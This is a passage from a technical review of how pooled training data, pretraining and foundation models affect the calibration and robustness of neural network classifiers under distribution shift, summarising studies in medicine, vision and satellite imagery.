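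$$\delta_{\text{train}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \Bigl(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\Bigr)\delta_2$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the distances of the two sources from the test data. If a hospital's own patients are at distance 0 and another's are at 0.4, equal numbers from each give a distance of 0.2, and three times as many from the second give 0.3. Real measures of distance do not average so neatly, but Shen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently distant source still increases the total. By this account, added data help most when a hospital has few records of its own and the new source resembles it.

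A simple classifier, trained to tell two hospitals' patients apart, provided an estimate of the distance between their datasets. The more easily it separated the patients, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, so the distance explains about 9% of the variation in performance, but differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with performance.

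The score was still useful for choosing sources. At one hospital, a model trained only on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a random mixture left it unchanged. However, adding the similar hospitals also reduced accuracy on the worst-off group of patients from 0.750 to 0.500, although such groups were small. The only deep network tested improved slightly at another hospital even with data from the three least similar hospitals, so adding dissimilar data may be less harmful for more flexible models.

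Pooling datasets can also fail to improve performance at a hospital that contributed no training data. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. The networks had an average AUC of 0.913 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.702 when tested on other datasets. Training on two datasets and testing on the third gave 0.695, no better than training on one. Randomly changing the colours of the training pictures raised the AUC of networks trained on a single dataset to 0.754 on the other datasets. The colour changes helped because they covered a way in which the datasets differed, whereas adding a second clinic's pictures apparently did not prepare the networks for the third clinic's.

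*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* gives a slightly more favourable result. A model trained on data from two Dutch hospitals matched each local model at its own hospital. At a third hospital, the combined model had an AUC of 71.1%, compared with 69.7% and 70.5% for the two local models. The 0.6-point lead over the better local model is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

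### Variety with the number of examples held constant

A few experiments test variety separately from size. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) compares two versions of a network that traces nerve fibres in brain scans, one trained on 20 people from six sites and the other on 20 people from one site. The six-site network scored 64.5 for overlap with the correct fibres, and the single-site network scored 62.7. Even at the site where the single-site network was trained, the six-site network scored slightly higher, 63.7 against 62.0. These gains are small compared with the variation between patients, but they suggest that variety can help without extra data.

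The effect was much larger in *REVELIO* (2025), where networks estimated how mentally demanding a task was for the person doing it. Replacing training data from a driving application with the same amount of data from several tasks raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.51 on three other tasks. But driving was a poor source for those tasks. Compared with the best single source, the mixture was at most 0.015 better on a memory test and up to 0.044 worse on a cooking video game. As with MSeg, the main benefit of a mixture was that it avoided the risk of choosing a poor single source.

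### What separates successes from failures

Label agreement made the largest difference in MSeg, and MiDaS would hardly have been possible without a loss that worked for all its sources. Label disagreement can be much harder to see than a missing class name. In *CalibCause* (2026), networks graded the severity of diabetic eye disease, and agreement with the human graders of the EyePACS dataset (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.746 to 0.524 when EyePACS was left out of training. The network ranked the pictures better than this score indicates. Moving the four boundaries between grades, using 200 labelled EyePACS pictures, raised agreement to 0.597, about a third of the way back. The same adjustment raised agreement by only 0.011 for a network that had trained on EyePACS. *CalibCause* attributes the gain to graders drawing the boundaries in different places, though a change in the pictures'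 appearance that shifted all the network's scores could have a similar effect.

The balance between sources determines which source's data the network fits best. Lambert and colleagues sampled their datasets equally, so each supplied 14% of the images. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would have drawn 65% from COCO and 2% from Cityscapes. Their comparisons vary the labels but not these proportions, so the contribution of equal sampling is unknown. For CLIP, Nguyen and colleagues found no proportion that was best for every test. Equal sampling may also harm calibration. By the end of training, the MSeg network had seen about 290 crops from each Cityscapes image, but only about 8 from each COCO image. A network that sees the same images so often can fit them almost perfectly and then keep becoming more confident.

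The third factor is whether the source predicts the label, as it does in nearly every composite dataset. In MSeg, pictures from a driving dataset almost never contain a kitchen sink. This does little harm, because those pictures show streets, and streets outside the dataset don't contain kitchen sinks either. In the chest X-rays, the clue was a mark of the hospital, and its connection with disease may not hold elsewhere. The glaucoma datasets had the same weakness, since 56% of the pictures in one show glaucoma and only 26% in another, but Rahman and colleagues did not test whether their networks used this difference.

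Making the sources harder to recognise might improve results on unseen datasets. With longer training, the MSeg network's harmonic mean on these datasets was 61.2 with smaller images and 59.8 with full-size ones. Lambert and colleagues conjecture that datasets look more alike at low resolution. The full-size version was slightly better on new images from the training sources, where recognising the source does no harm.

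### Direct comparisons of calibration

Some recent studies train models on combined and narrower datasets and compare the quality of their predicted probabilities on the same test data. Most report the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and the ability to separate the classes. A change in the score is good evidence about calibration only if that ability stays about the same.

The clearest figures come from *Rapid prediction of vancomycin-resistant Enterococcus faecium using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry*. The task was to predict from a bacterial sample's protein profile whether the bacteria would resist an antibiotic. The classifier was not a deep network but a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new sample the label of the most similar training samples. All four versions in *Rapid prediction of vancomycin-resistant Enterococcus faecium using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry* were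 tested on later samples from the local hospital:

| Training data | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One outside source | 0.500 | 0.301 |
| Four outside sources | 0.509 | 0.294 |
| Local data and one outside source | 0.826 | 0.122 |
| Local data and four outside sources | 0.818 | 0.167 |

Without local data, training on four sources was hardly better than training on one. Both gave a worse Brier score than the 0.25 a classifier would get by always predicting 50%. With local data, going from one outside source to four barely changed the AUC but raised the Brier score by more than a third. Since the samples were still ranked about as well, the worse probabilities suggest a loss of calibration.

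*ActiTect*, a study of screening for a sleep disorder from wrist movements, found something similar. Pooling several clinics' recordings left the AUC about the same but slightly lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ill and healthy people. Including one particular clinic's recordings consistently raised the Brier score. Measuring only the AUC would have missed the harm in both studies, because AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on their values.

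Results from language models are more favourable. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes, small models that take a language model's internal activity as input, to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Probes trained on both trivia and school mathematics usually had the best or second-best Brier score on related tests, such as harder mathematics and other factual questions. Probes trained on one dataset were typically best on new questions from that dataset. On MMLU and GPQA, two broad tests of academic knowledge, neither kind of probe was consistently better. Combining datasets therefore helped on questions similar to one of the sources, but not reliably on less similar questions, where overconfidence tends to be worst.

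*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains predictors to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. Training them on both MMLU and a trivia dataset, instead of only the dataset used for testing, improved accuracy and AUC on both tests. It also improved calibration on MMLU, but the paper reports no such improvement for trivia and recommends that developers still consider correcting the probabilities separately for each dataset.

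## Experiments comparing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch

Instead of pooling datasets, many developers pretrain a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for their own task. The two datasets can have different classes and labelling rules without conflict, because the final network predicts the second dataset's classes. However, most pretraining uses one very large source, so pretraining experiments mainly test the effect of more data.

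The two main studies of pretraining and calibration seem to disagree. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that pretraining cut calibration error by half or more. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that increasing pretraining data more than two hundredfold had no consistent effect on calibration.

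### Some pretraining compared with none

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues argued that pretraining on ImageNet only saves time, because networks trained from scratch became just as accurate if they trained for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accepted this for accuracy but not for calibration. They pretrained 40-layer residual networks on a version of ImageNet with very small images, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes. They compared these networks with networks of the same design trained from scratch.

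Their main measure was the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps between accuracy and confidence before averaging them:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The ten predictions in the first section's worked example have an ECE of 12.4% and an RMS error of 15.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the mean absolute error, which is ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

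| Measure and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, from scratch | 6.4% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| RMS error, pretrained | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute error, from scratch | 2.9% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Mean absolute error, pretrained | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The improvement was largest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Hendrycks and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these networks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more correct answers and how much from lower confidence.

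Two controls tested whether the gain depended on what the pretraining pictures showed. When the network was pretrained on Places365, which contains pictures of places, its RMS error on CIFAR-10 was 3.1%, almost as low as with ImageNet. For the Tiny ImageNet tests, Hendrycks and colleagues always removed that dataset's 200 classes from the pretraining data, so the network had not already seen the same kinds of objects. In some runs they also removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, but they report those runs only for other tests, such as resistance to wrong labels, where the removal made little difference.

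The choice of pretraining dataset mattered more when the training labels were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 labels and averaged the resulting error rates. The average was 55.4% for networks trained from scratch, 49.5% after pretraining on Places365 and 39.1% after pretraining on ImageNet. Places365 therefore reduced the average error by only about a third as much as ImageNet did.

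### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, using low confidence as the sign that a picture belongs to none of the network's classes. The AUC here is the probability that an unfamiliar picture gets a lower confidence than a familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. On average, pretraining raised it for all three tasks. Their full results cover eight kinds of unfamiliar picture, and separating the two that consist of pure random noise changes the impression considerably:

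| Task | All eight kinds, from scratch | All eight kinds, pretrained | Random noise, from scratch | Random noise, pretrained | Other six kinds, from scratch | Other six kinds, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 50.6% | 97.7% | 75.7% | 78.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 74.8% |

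Most of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from noise, which the network trained from scratch could not distinguish from real photographs by its confidence. On the other six kinds of picture, the average gain was 2.6 points, compared with 13.7 across all kinds. For Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection slightly worse on all three collections of natural photographs, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Users are far more likely to submit an unexpected photograph than random noise, so the results on photographs matter more. Pretraining reliably helped only on CIFAR-10, where detection improved for every kind of picture.

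### More pretraining data compared with less

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers. To study pretraining, they used BiT (Big Transfer), a family of residual networks that its developers had pretrained on datasets of three sizes. All the networks were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives their ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures after temperature scaling:

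| Pretraining data | Number of pictures | ECE, smaller network (26 million parameters) | ECE, larger network (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller network's ECE hardly changed, while the larger network's rose by 14% and then fell by 24%. Accuracy, however, improved with more data, especially in larger networks. Minderer and colleagues call the increase in data 300-fold, but by their own counts it was about 230-fold.

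These networks also differed in how long they had pretrained, so Minderer and colleagues trained more BiT networks to separate the effect of pretraining length from that of dataset size. Changing the number of pictures while keeping the number of training steps fixed had little consistent effect on calibration. With the number of pictures fixed, longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of large networks, it reduced the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

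Part of every ECE this small is sampling noise. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test pictures into 100 bins of 400. If a perfectly calibrated network had 80% confidence in one bin, its measured accuracy there would still differ from 80% by about 1.6 percentage points on average, by chance alone. The noise is smaller where accuracy is close to 100%, so it inflates the ECE of less accurate networks more. Depending on the number of bins, the more accurate BiT networks could appear better or worse calibrated than the others. Extra pretraining data raised accuracy and so reduced this noise, which means calibration could have worsened slightly even if the ECE stayed constant.

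Architecture made a clearer difference than the amount of data. At the same accuracy, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were better calibrated than BiT networks, whichever dataset BiT had been pretrained on. Neither design relies on convolutions, the small filters that a residual network slides across a picture. ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional family, was worse calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy, even though it was trained on social media pictures with billions of hashtags as labels. Mainly because network size and pretraining could not explain the differences, Minderer and colleagues infer that architecture matters, and they offer the absence of convolutions only as a likely reason.

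They also asked how much calibration matters when a system can refer doubtful cases to a person. The largest BiT network had an error rate 8 points lower than the smallest, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The larger network still had the lower total penalty for mistakes and referrals when the system referred up to 70% of cases. Better accuracy can therefore justify more pretraining data even if calibration stays the same.

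### How both results can be right

Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training pictures each, while Minderer and colleagues compared more pretraining with less on ImageNet, which has 26 times as many. According to the theory of Błasiok and colleagues, a network becomes overconfident when its loss is much lower on its training data than on new data. That gap tends to be smaller on a large dataset, which leaves less overconfidence for pretraining to correct.

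The size of the task probably matters more than whether a network gets some pretraining data or more of it. The smallest pretraining set in the BiT comparison was ImageNet, which was also the fine-tuning dataset, so the networks pretrained on it saw no outside data. They were about as well calibrated as networks pretrained with 300 million extra images.

Temperature scaling explains another part of the disagreement. Minderer and colleagues' figures were measured after scaling, which removes general overconfidence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' main results were measured before it. Guo and colleagues had already removed most of their CIFAR-100 network's miscalibration with a single temperature, so pretraining may largely have corrected an error that is easy to correct in other ways. When Hendrycks and colleagues added temperature scaling to pretraining on Tiny ImageNet, the RMS error fell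 only from 4.15% to 3.55%. They give no figure for scaling without pretraining, which a developer would need to choose between the two. But scaling cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Minderer and colleagues also found no consistent effect of pretraining data before scaling.

More pretraining data seems to improve calibration on small tasks when the test data differ from the training data. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks on several tasks. For one task, PACS, which has just under 10,000 pictures in seven classes, they trained the networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches and tested them on artworks. Among networks of the same architecture, those pretrained on 12 to 14 million pictures had a lower expected calibration error on the artworks than those pretrained on 1.4 million. *Where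 are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), an audit of image classifiers, also attributes better calibration under shift to pretraining rather than network size.

Much of this improvement could come from higher accuracy. In Naganuma and colleagues' study, a standard residual network classified 88.1% of the artworks correctly, and the best network classified 96.7% correctly. If both networks were 99% confident on average, overconfidence would still fall from about 11 percentage points to about 2. The comparison also relies on released networks, which differ in more than the size of their pretraining set. The larger sets had at least 12,000 classes and the smallest had 1,000, so the variety of the data increased along with the amount.

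### Training length

The networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared differed in more than pretraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, but trained the networks without pretraining for 100 epochs. Fine-tuning also used a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and no dropout.

Repeatedly training on the same data can by itself cause overconfidence, as Guo and colleagues saw when their network's test loss rose late in training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this to explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident and others are well calibrated. Developers of classifiers usually watch the error rate and often keep training after the test loss starts to rise, whereas developers of language models tend to stop before then. Some of the gain attributed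 to pretraining could therefore come from stopping training sooner.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat short fine-tuning as one of pretraining's advantages. They show that a network trained for a long time on data with many wrong labels eventually memorises the wrong labels, and point out that a pretrained network needs only a few epochs. This is a practical benefit, since a network trained from scratch usually needs many more epochs to become accurate. But if short fine-tuning explains the better calibration, the extra pictures help by making a shorter run possible, not by teaching the network what it doesn't know. Testing this would require fine-tuning a pretrained network for 100 epochs, or stopping a network trained from scratch when its loss on held-out data is lowest. Hendrycks and colleagues report neither for calibration.

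The BiT results suggest that repeating images matters less when the dataset is large. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained on its images during both pretraining and fine-tuning, while those pretrained on JFT-300 were trained on them only during fine-tuning, yet calibration was similar.

A study of molecules comes closer to providing the missing control. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the likely size of their own error. The data included 5,000 energies from a precise calculation and 50,000 from an approximation that takes less computation. One set of networks trained only on the precise energies, while the other pretrained on the approximate energies and was then fine-tuned on the precise ones. The researchers kept the version of each network with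 the lowest loss on held-out data. Networks trained from scratch reached that point after 30 to 111 epochs, and pretrained networks reached it after one to three epochs of fine-tuning.

With this control, pretraining still made the predictions more accurate on all four test sets. It also made the estimated errors better at ranking predictions from most to least reliable. Pretraining slightly improved calibration (the accuracy of the size of the estimated errors) for familiar molecules and for molecules absent from the training data, but substantially worsened it for atoms in higher-energy arrangements. Calibration error for these arrangements was about four times as high as for familiar ones without pretraining, and seven times as high with it. The networks were most overconfident on these arrangements, which neither stage of training had included. A correction fitted on familiar data did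 not fix the problem.

Tolloso and colleagues also let training continue past the best point. They split each estimate into an aleatoric part, which each network predicts, and an epistemic part, which is ensemble disagreement. The aleatoric part became far too small on new data, and did so faster after pretraining. Its calibration error, which exceeds 1 only when estimates are too small, reached about 80 on unseen molecules after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with about 14 after 300 epochs from scratch. The epistemic part degraded less, so the total estimate was less affected. The experiment covers only one type of network and one task, but it shows that a pretrained network can lose its calibration sooner than one trained from scratch if fine-tuning goes on too long.

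*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes a more general form of the same problem, in which well-calibrated pretrained models tend to become miscalibrated during fine-tuning because repeated passes through a small dataset bring back overfitting. Overlap between the fine-tuning data and what the model already knows may make this worse. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B language model on equal-sized sets of mathematics questions, and calibration grew worse as the share of questions the model could already answer increased. If this holds in general, very broad pretraining has a drawback, because more of any later dataset will already be familiar to the model.

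### Amount, variety and number of sources

Neither main study varied the number of pretraining sources while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet and Places365 only separately. The BiT comparison moved from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many images and 21 times as many classes. The runs with subsets of one dataset separate the effect of data amount from that of training length, but each uses a single source.

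Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the diversity of the pretraining data while keeping its size fixed, but they measured robustness instead of calibration. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then measured the networks' effective robustness on photographs from cameras in new places.

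The amount of pretraining data affected robustness much more than the choice of classes or dataset. Pretraining on 5,000 pictures gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, while 25,000 gave a noticeable improvement. With the total fixed at either 60,000 or 300,000 pictures, using four times as many classes, each with a quarter as many pictures, made no difference. Drawing each broad class from 12 subclasses instead of 4 also had no effect. ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants, animals and fungi, gave similar robustness at 150,000 pictures each, and pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining on its animals.

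These results count against the idea that variety matters more than the number of examples, but all the datasets compared were already quite varied. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more diversity adds little beyond a certain level, and they note that a dataset made of one repeated picture would fail. Computer-generated fractals, which look nothing like photographs, were much less useful than the same number of natural pictures. The experiments compare sources without mixing them and cover only one wildlife task. On some other tasks, such as classifying satellite images, pretraining does not produce this kind of robustness.

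The choice of pretraining source has a larger effect without fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues compared CLIP models and found that even the benefit of adding pictures from the same source depended on the source and the test. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models from several sources on the wildlife photographs, all the models followed the same trend. Fine-tuning may therefore remove much of the difference between pretraining sources, at least in robustness.

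Calibration also depends on the source of the training data when CLIP models are used without fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on OpenAI's collection and models trained on LAION formed separate groups when plotted by accuracy and calibration error. Those trained on 80 million LAION pictures were worse calibrated than networks trained on ImageNet alone. This qualifies Minderer and colleagues' finding that CLIP is well calibrated for its accuracy, since they had tested mainly models trained on OpenAI's collection. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference between sources, so the source had mainly affected the models' general level of confidence. After scaling, CLIP models were better calibrated than other networks of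 similar accuracy.

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained networks to identify 17 kinds of animal in photographs from automatic cameras in Kenya. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy. Further pretraining on similar photographs from the Serengeti, in Tanzania, did not make these networks more accurate, but they then needed fewer epochs of training on the Kenyan photographs. The Serengeti photographs slightly improved the accuracy of networks that had not been pretrained on ImageNet.

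Hockerts and colleagues trained every network until it classified 97% of its training pictures correctly. The networks therefore fitted their data about equally closely, which avoids one problem in the comparison of 10 epochs with 100. But the second source had only around 11,000 pictures, while the first had more than a million, and the test pictures came from the same Kenyan project as the training pictures. A second source might still help networks classify pictures from cameras elsewhere, and it might affect calibration, which Hockerts and colleagues did not measure.

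Two other studies from 2026 vary the number of sources, but in small models that estimate how reliable a language model's answers are. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trained such a model on many classification datasets and found that using only half of them noticeably raised ECE. Halving the datasets presumably also removed many of the examples, so either change could have caused the increase.

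*Pinocchio* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty. Estimators trained on answers from one language model had an AUC between 0.672 and 0.759 on answers from other models, while one trained on the pooled answers reached 0.878. The pooled set had more examples as well as more variety. Variety probably contributed to the gain, because 2,000 examples were enough to reach 91% of full performance, while the best single-model estimator reached only 86%. This inference fails if the single-model sets had far fewer than 2,000 examples. AUC also does not measure calibration.

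## Audits of broadly trained vision models under distribution shift

Many developers download a pretrained network instead of training their own. An audit runs many such networks through the same tests to measure how they behave when the data change. Released networks differ in architecture, size, loss function and training length as well as in training data, so an audit cannot show which part of their training is responsible for that behavior.

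In Hekler and colleagues' audit of six image classifiers, a vision transformer had an ECE of 0.038 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, while ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had an ECE of 0.094. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K (also called ImageNet-22K) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. As in Minderer and colleagues' comparison of model families, the pretraining pictures cannot explain the difference, but architecture, regularisation and training schedule all could. None of the audits in this section varies the number of pretraining sources, so they provide evidence about broad pretraining but not about combining datasets.

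### Foundation models compared with training from scratch

The audit in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Each task has familiar test data and test data that differ from the training data in a realistic way:

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data |
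|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | EyePACS, from the US | Collections from France and India |
| Breast density | One mammography scanner | Mainly other scanners |
| Tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Animal species | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |
| 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |
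| 17 groups of living things | Some members of each group | Other members |
| 30 broader groups | Some members of each group | Other members |

The researchers trained some classifiers from random weights, using six architectures, and started others from foundation models. DINOv2 and MAE were pretrained on unlabeled images, and CLIP and SigLIP on captioned images. For the four medical tasks, the researchers added BioMedCLIP, which was pretrained on captioned biomedical images. They trained every classifier with five loss functions.

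Roschewitz and colleagues found that, on both familiar and shifted data, the fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied afterwards. They chart the difference and call it substantial, but give no average figure. The comparison was demanding because the classifiers trained from scratch used one of the best corrections in the study.

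They rule out network size as the cause because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and the same vision transformer was better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than from random ones.

Higher accuracy probably explains part of the improvement, as in Naganuma and colleagues' tests on artworks. The fine-tuned foundation models classified shifted images more accurately, and their advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which partly reflects accuracy. Broader training data may also have helped, since captioned web images are likely to include clip art and sketches. Drawings are therefore probably more familiar to a network based on CLIP than to one trained only on photographs. That would be a benefit of broad data, but the audit does not test for it.

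Changing the loss function could also improve calibration considerably without extra data. One of the five losses combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Label smoothing makes the one-hot label slightly less certain. At the strength used here, a picture of a cat in a ten-class task has a label of 0.955 for "cat" and 0.005 for each other class. Entropy regularisation lowers the loss when the network spreads its probability more evenly. For networks trained from scratch, the combination halved ECE on shifted data in two tasks, compared with cross-entropy, and gave the lowest uncorrected ECE in seven of the eight tasks. After the researchers corrected the trained networks' probabilities, no loss function was consistently better than cross-entropy.

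### Fitting the correction with a few unrelated pictures

Roschewitz and colleagues fitted temperatures on familiar pictures alone, and also on familiar pictures mixed with photographs of textures unrelated to the eight tasks. They used about one texture for every ten familiar pictures and labelled each texture with an equal probability for every class. Confident predictions about textures increase the loss, so adding textures raises the best temperature.

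Suppose a two-class network has 90% confidence on every picture and is right 90% of the time on familiar ones. Fitted on 1,000 familiar pictures, temperature scaling leaves its confidence unchanged. With 100 textures added, the best confidence becomes

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} \approx 0.864$$

The network is now underconfident by 3.6 percentage points on familiar pictures. On shifted pictures, where it might be right only 80% of the time, its overconfidence falls from 10 points to 6.4.

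The real networks showed the same trade-off. Corrections fitted with textures gave the best calibration on shifted data, even for medical images, but in five of the eight tasks calibration on shifted data conflicted with calibration on familiar data. Computing a separate temperature for each image had no significant advantage over ordinary temperature scaling when both used textures. Fitting the correction teaches the network nothing about the task, so it reduces overconfidence but not errors.

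Averaging the probabilities of three networks also improved calibration on both kinds of data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration in the study. Averaging lowers confidence where networks disagree. For example, if three networks give illness a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63.

Correcting each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data than correcting the average, but worse calibration on familiar data in five tasks. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks produces slightly underconfident predictions on familiar pictures. Fitting a temperature to the average removes that underconfidence, but it also raises confidence on shifted pictures, where lower confidence was useful. Adding textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

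### Satellite images and ordinary photographs

The advantage over training from scratch does not show which kind of pretraining data is best for calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet. They first searched 152 papers that introduced foundation models for satellite images and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

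Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters with no pretraining. The researchers froze the encoders' weights and trained only a linear layer on top to classify images. They used four datasets and distorted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

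| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, grade 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, grade 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, grade 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. Nearly all the encoders became overconfident when the images were distorted, and the satellite group had the higher average ECE at every grade of all three distortions. The satellite group was also slightly less accurate on distorted images, though this varied between datasets. Pretraining on the kind of image the task uses therefore gave no protection against distortion.

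However, the groups overlap. At the third grade of cloud, ECE ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 in the satellite group and from 0.09 to 0.30 in the photograph group. The best satellite encoder, Panopticon, did better than most of the encoders pretrained on photographs. Its developers designed it to accept images from any sensor, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that its varied pretraining may have helped. This result is the closest the audit comes to supporting composite data, but it comes from only one encoder.

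The groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the pretraining images may not be the cause. A few encoders allow closer comparisons. DINOv3-Sat is a large vision transformer that learned from satellite images without labels. ConvNeXt-L learned from photographs by a similar method but has a different architecture, and ViT-L/16 has a similar architecture but learned from labelled photographs. At the third grade of cloud, DINOv3-Sat had an ECE of 0.33, compared with 0.26 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.21 for ViT-L/16. The gaps were larger under noise, where DINOv3-Sat had an ECE of 0.71, compared with 0.28 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.43 for ViT-L/16. Both comparisons agree with the group averages, although in each the encoders differ in more than their pretraining data.

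Lehmann and colleagues also tested segmentation on five datasets, using noise and blur but no simulated cloud. From clean images to the most severe blur, calibration error grew by an average factor of 4.75 for satellite encoders and 3.47 for the other encoders. The factors were closer under noise, at 8.30 and 7.34. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups.

### Corrections that fail under cloud

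Fitting a temperature on 400 clean images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. At the third grade of cloud, ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph group. Ovadia and colleagues had found a similar weakness with distorted photographs.

Ensembles helped less than they did in Roschewitz and colleagues' audit. They lowered ECE at this grade by an average of about 0.04 for satellite encoders and less than 0.01 for the others. Each ensemble consisted of five linear layers on the same frozen encoder. If cloud removes information from the encoder's output, all five layers lack it and can be wrong at the same time. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained classifiers, whose predictions can differ for more reasons.

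Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process was more effective. A Gaussian process averages over many functions that fit the training data, and its predictions are less confident where those functions differ. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The texture results showed a similar tradeoff between calibration on shifted data and performance on familiar data.

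Lehmann and colleagues found that the encoders' rankings by ECE on clean images and at the third grade of cloud were nearly unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of only 0.07 (identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ near 0). Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images therefore would not have solved the problem either.

Confidence also became less useful for deciding which images to refer to a person. On severely distorted images, setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence barely improved accuracy. Confidence was therefore poor at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, which is a separate problem from overconfidence.

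### Embeddings that hardly move

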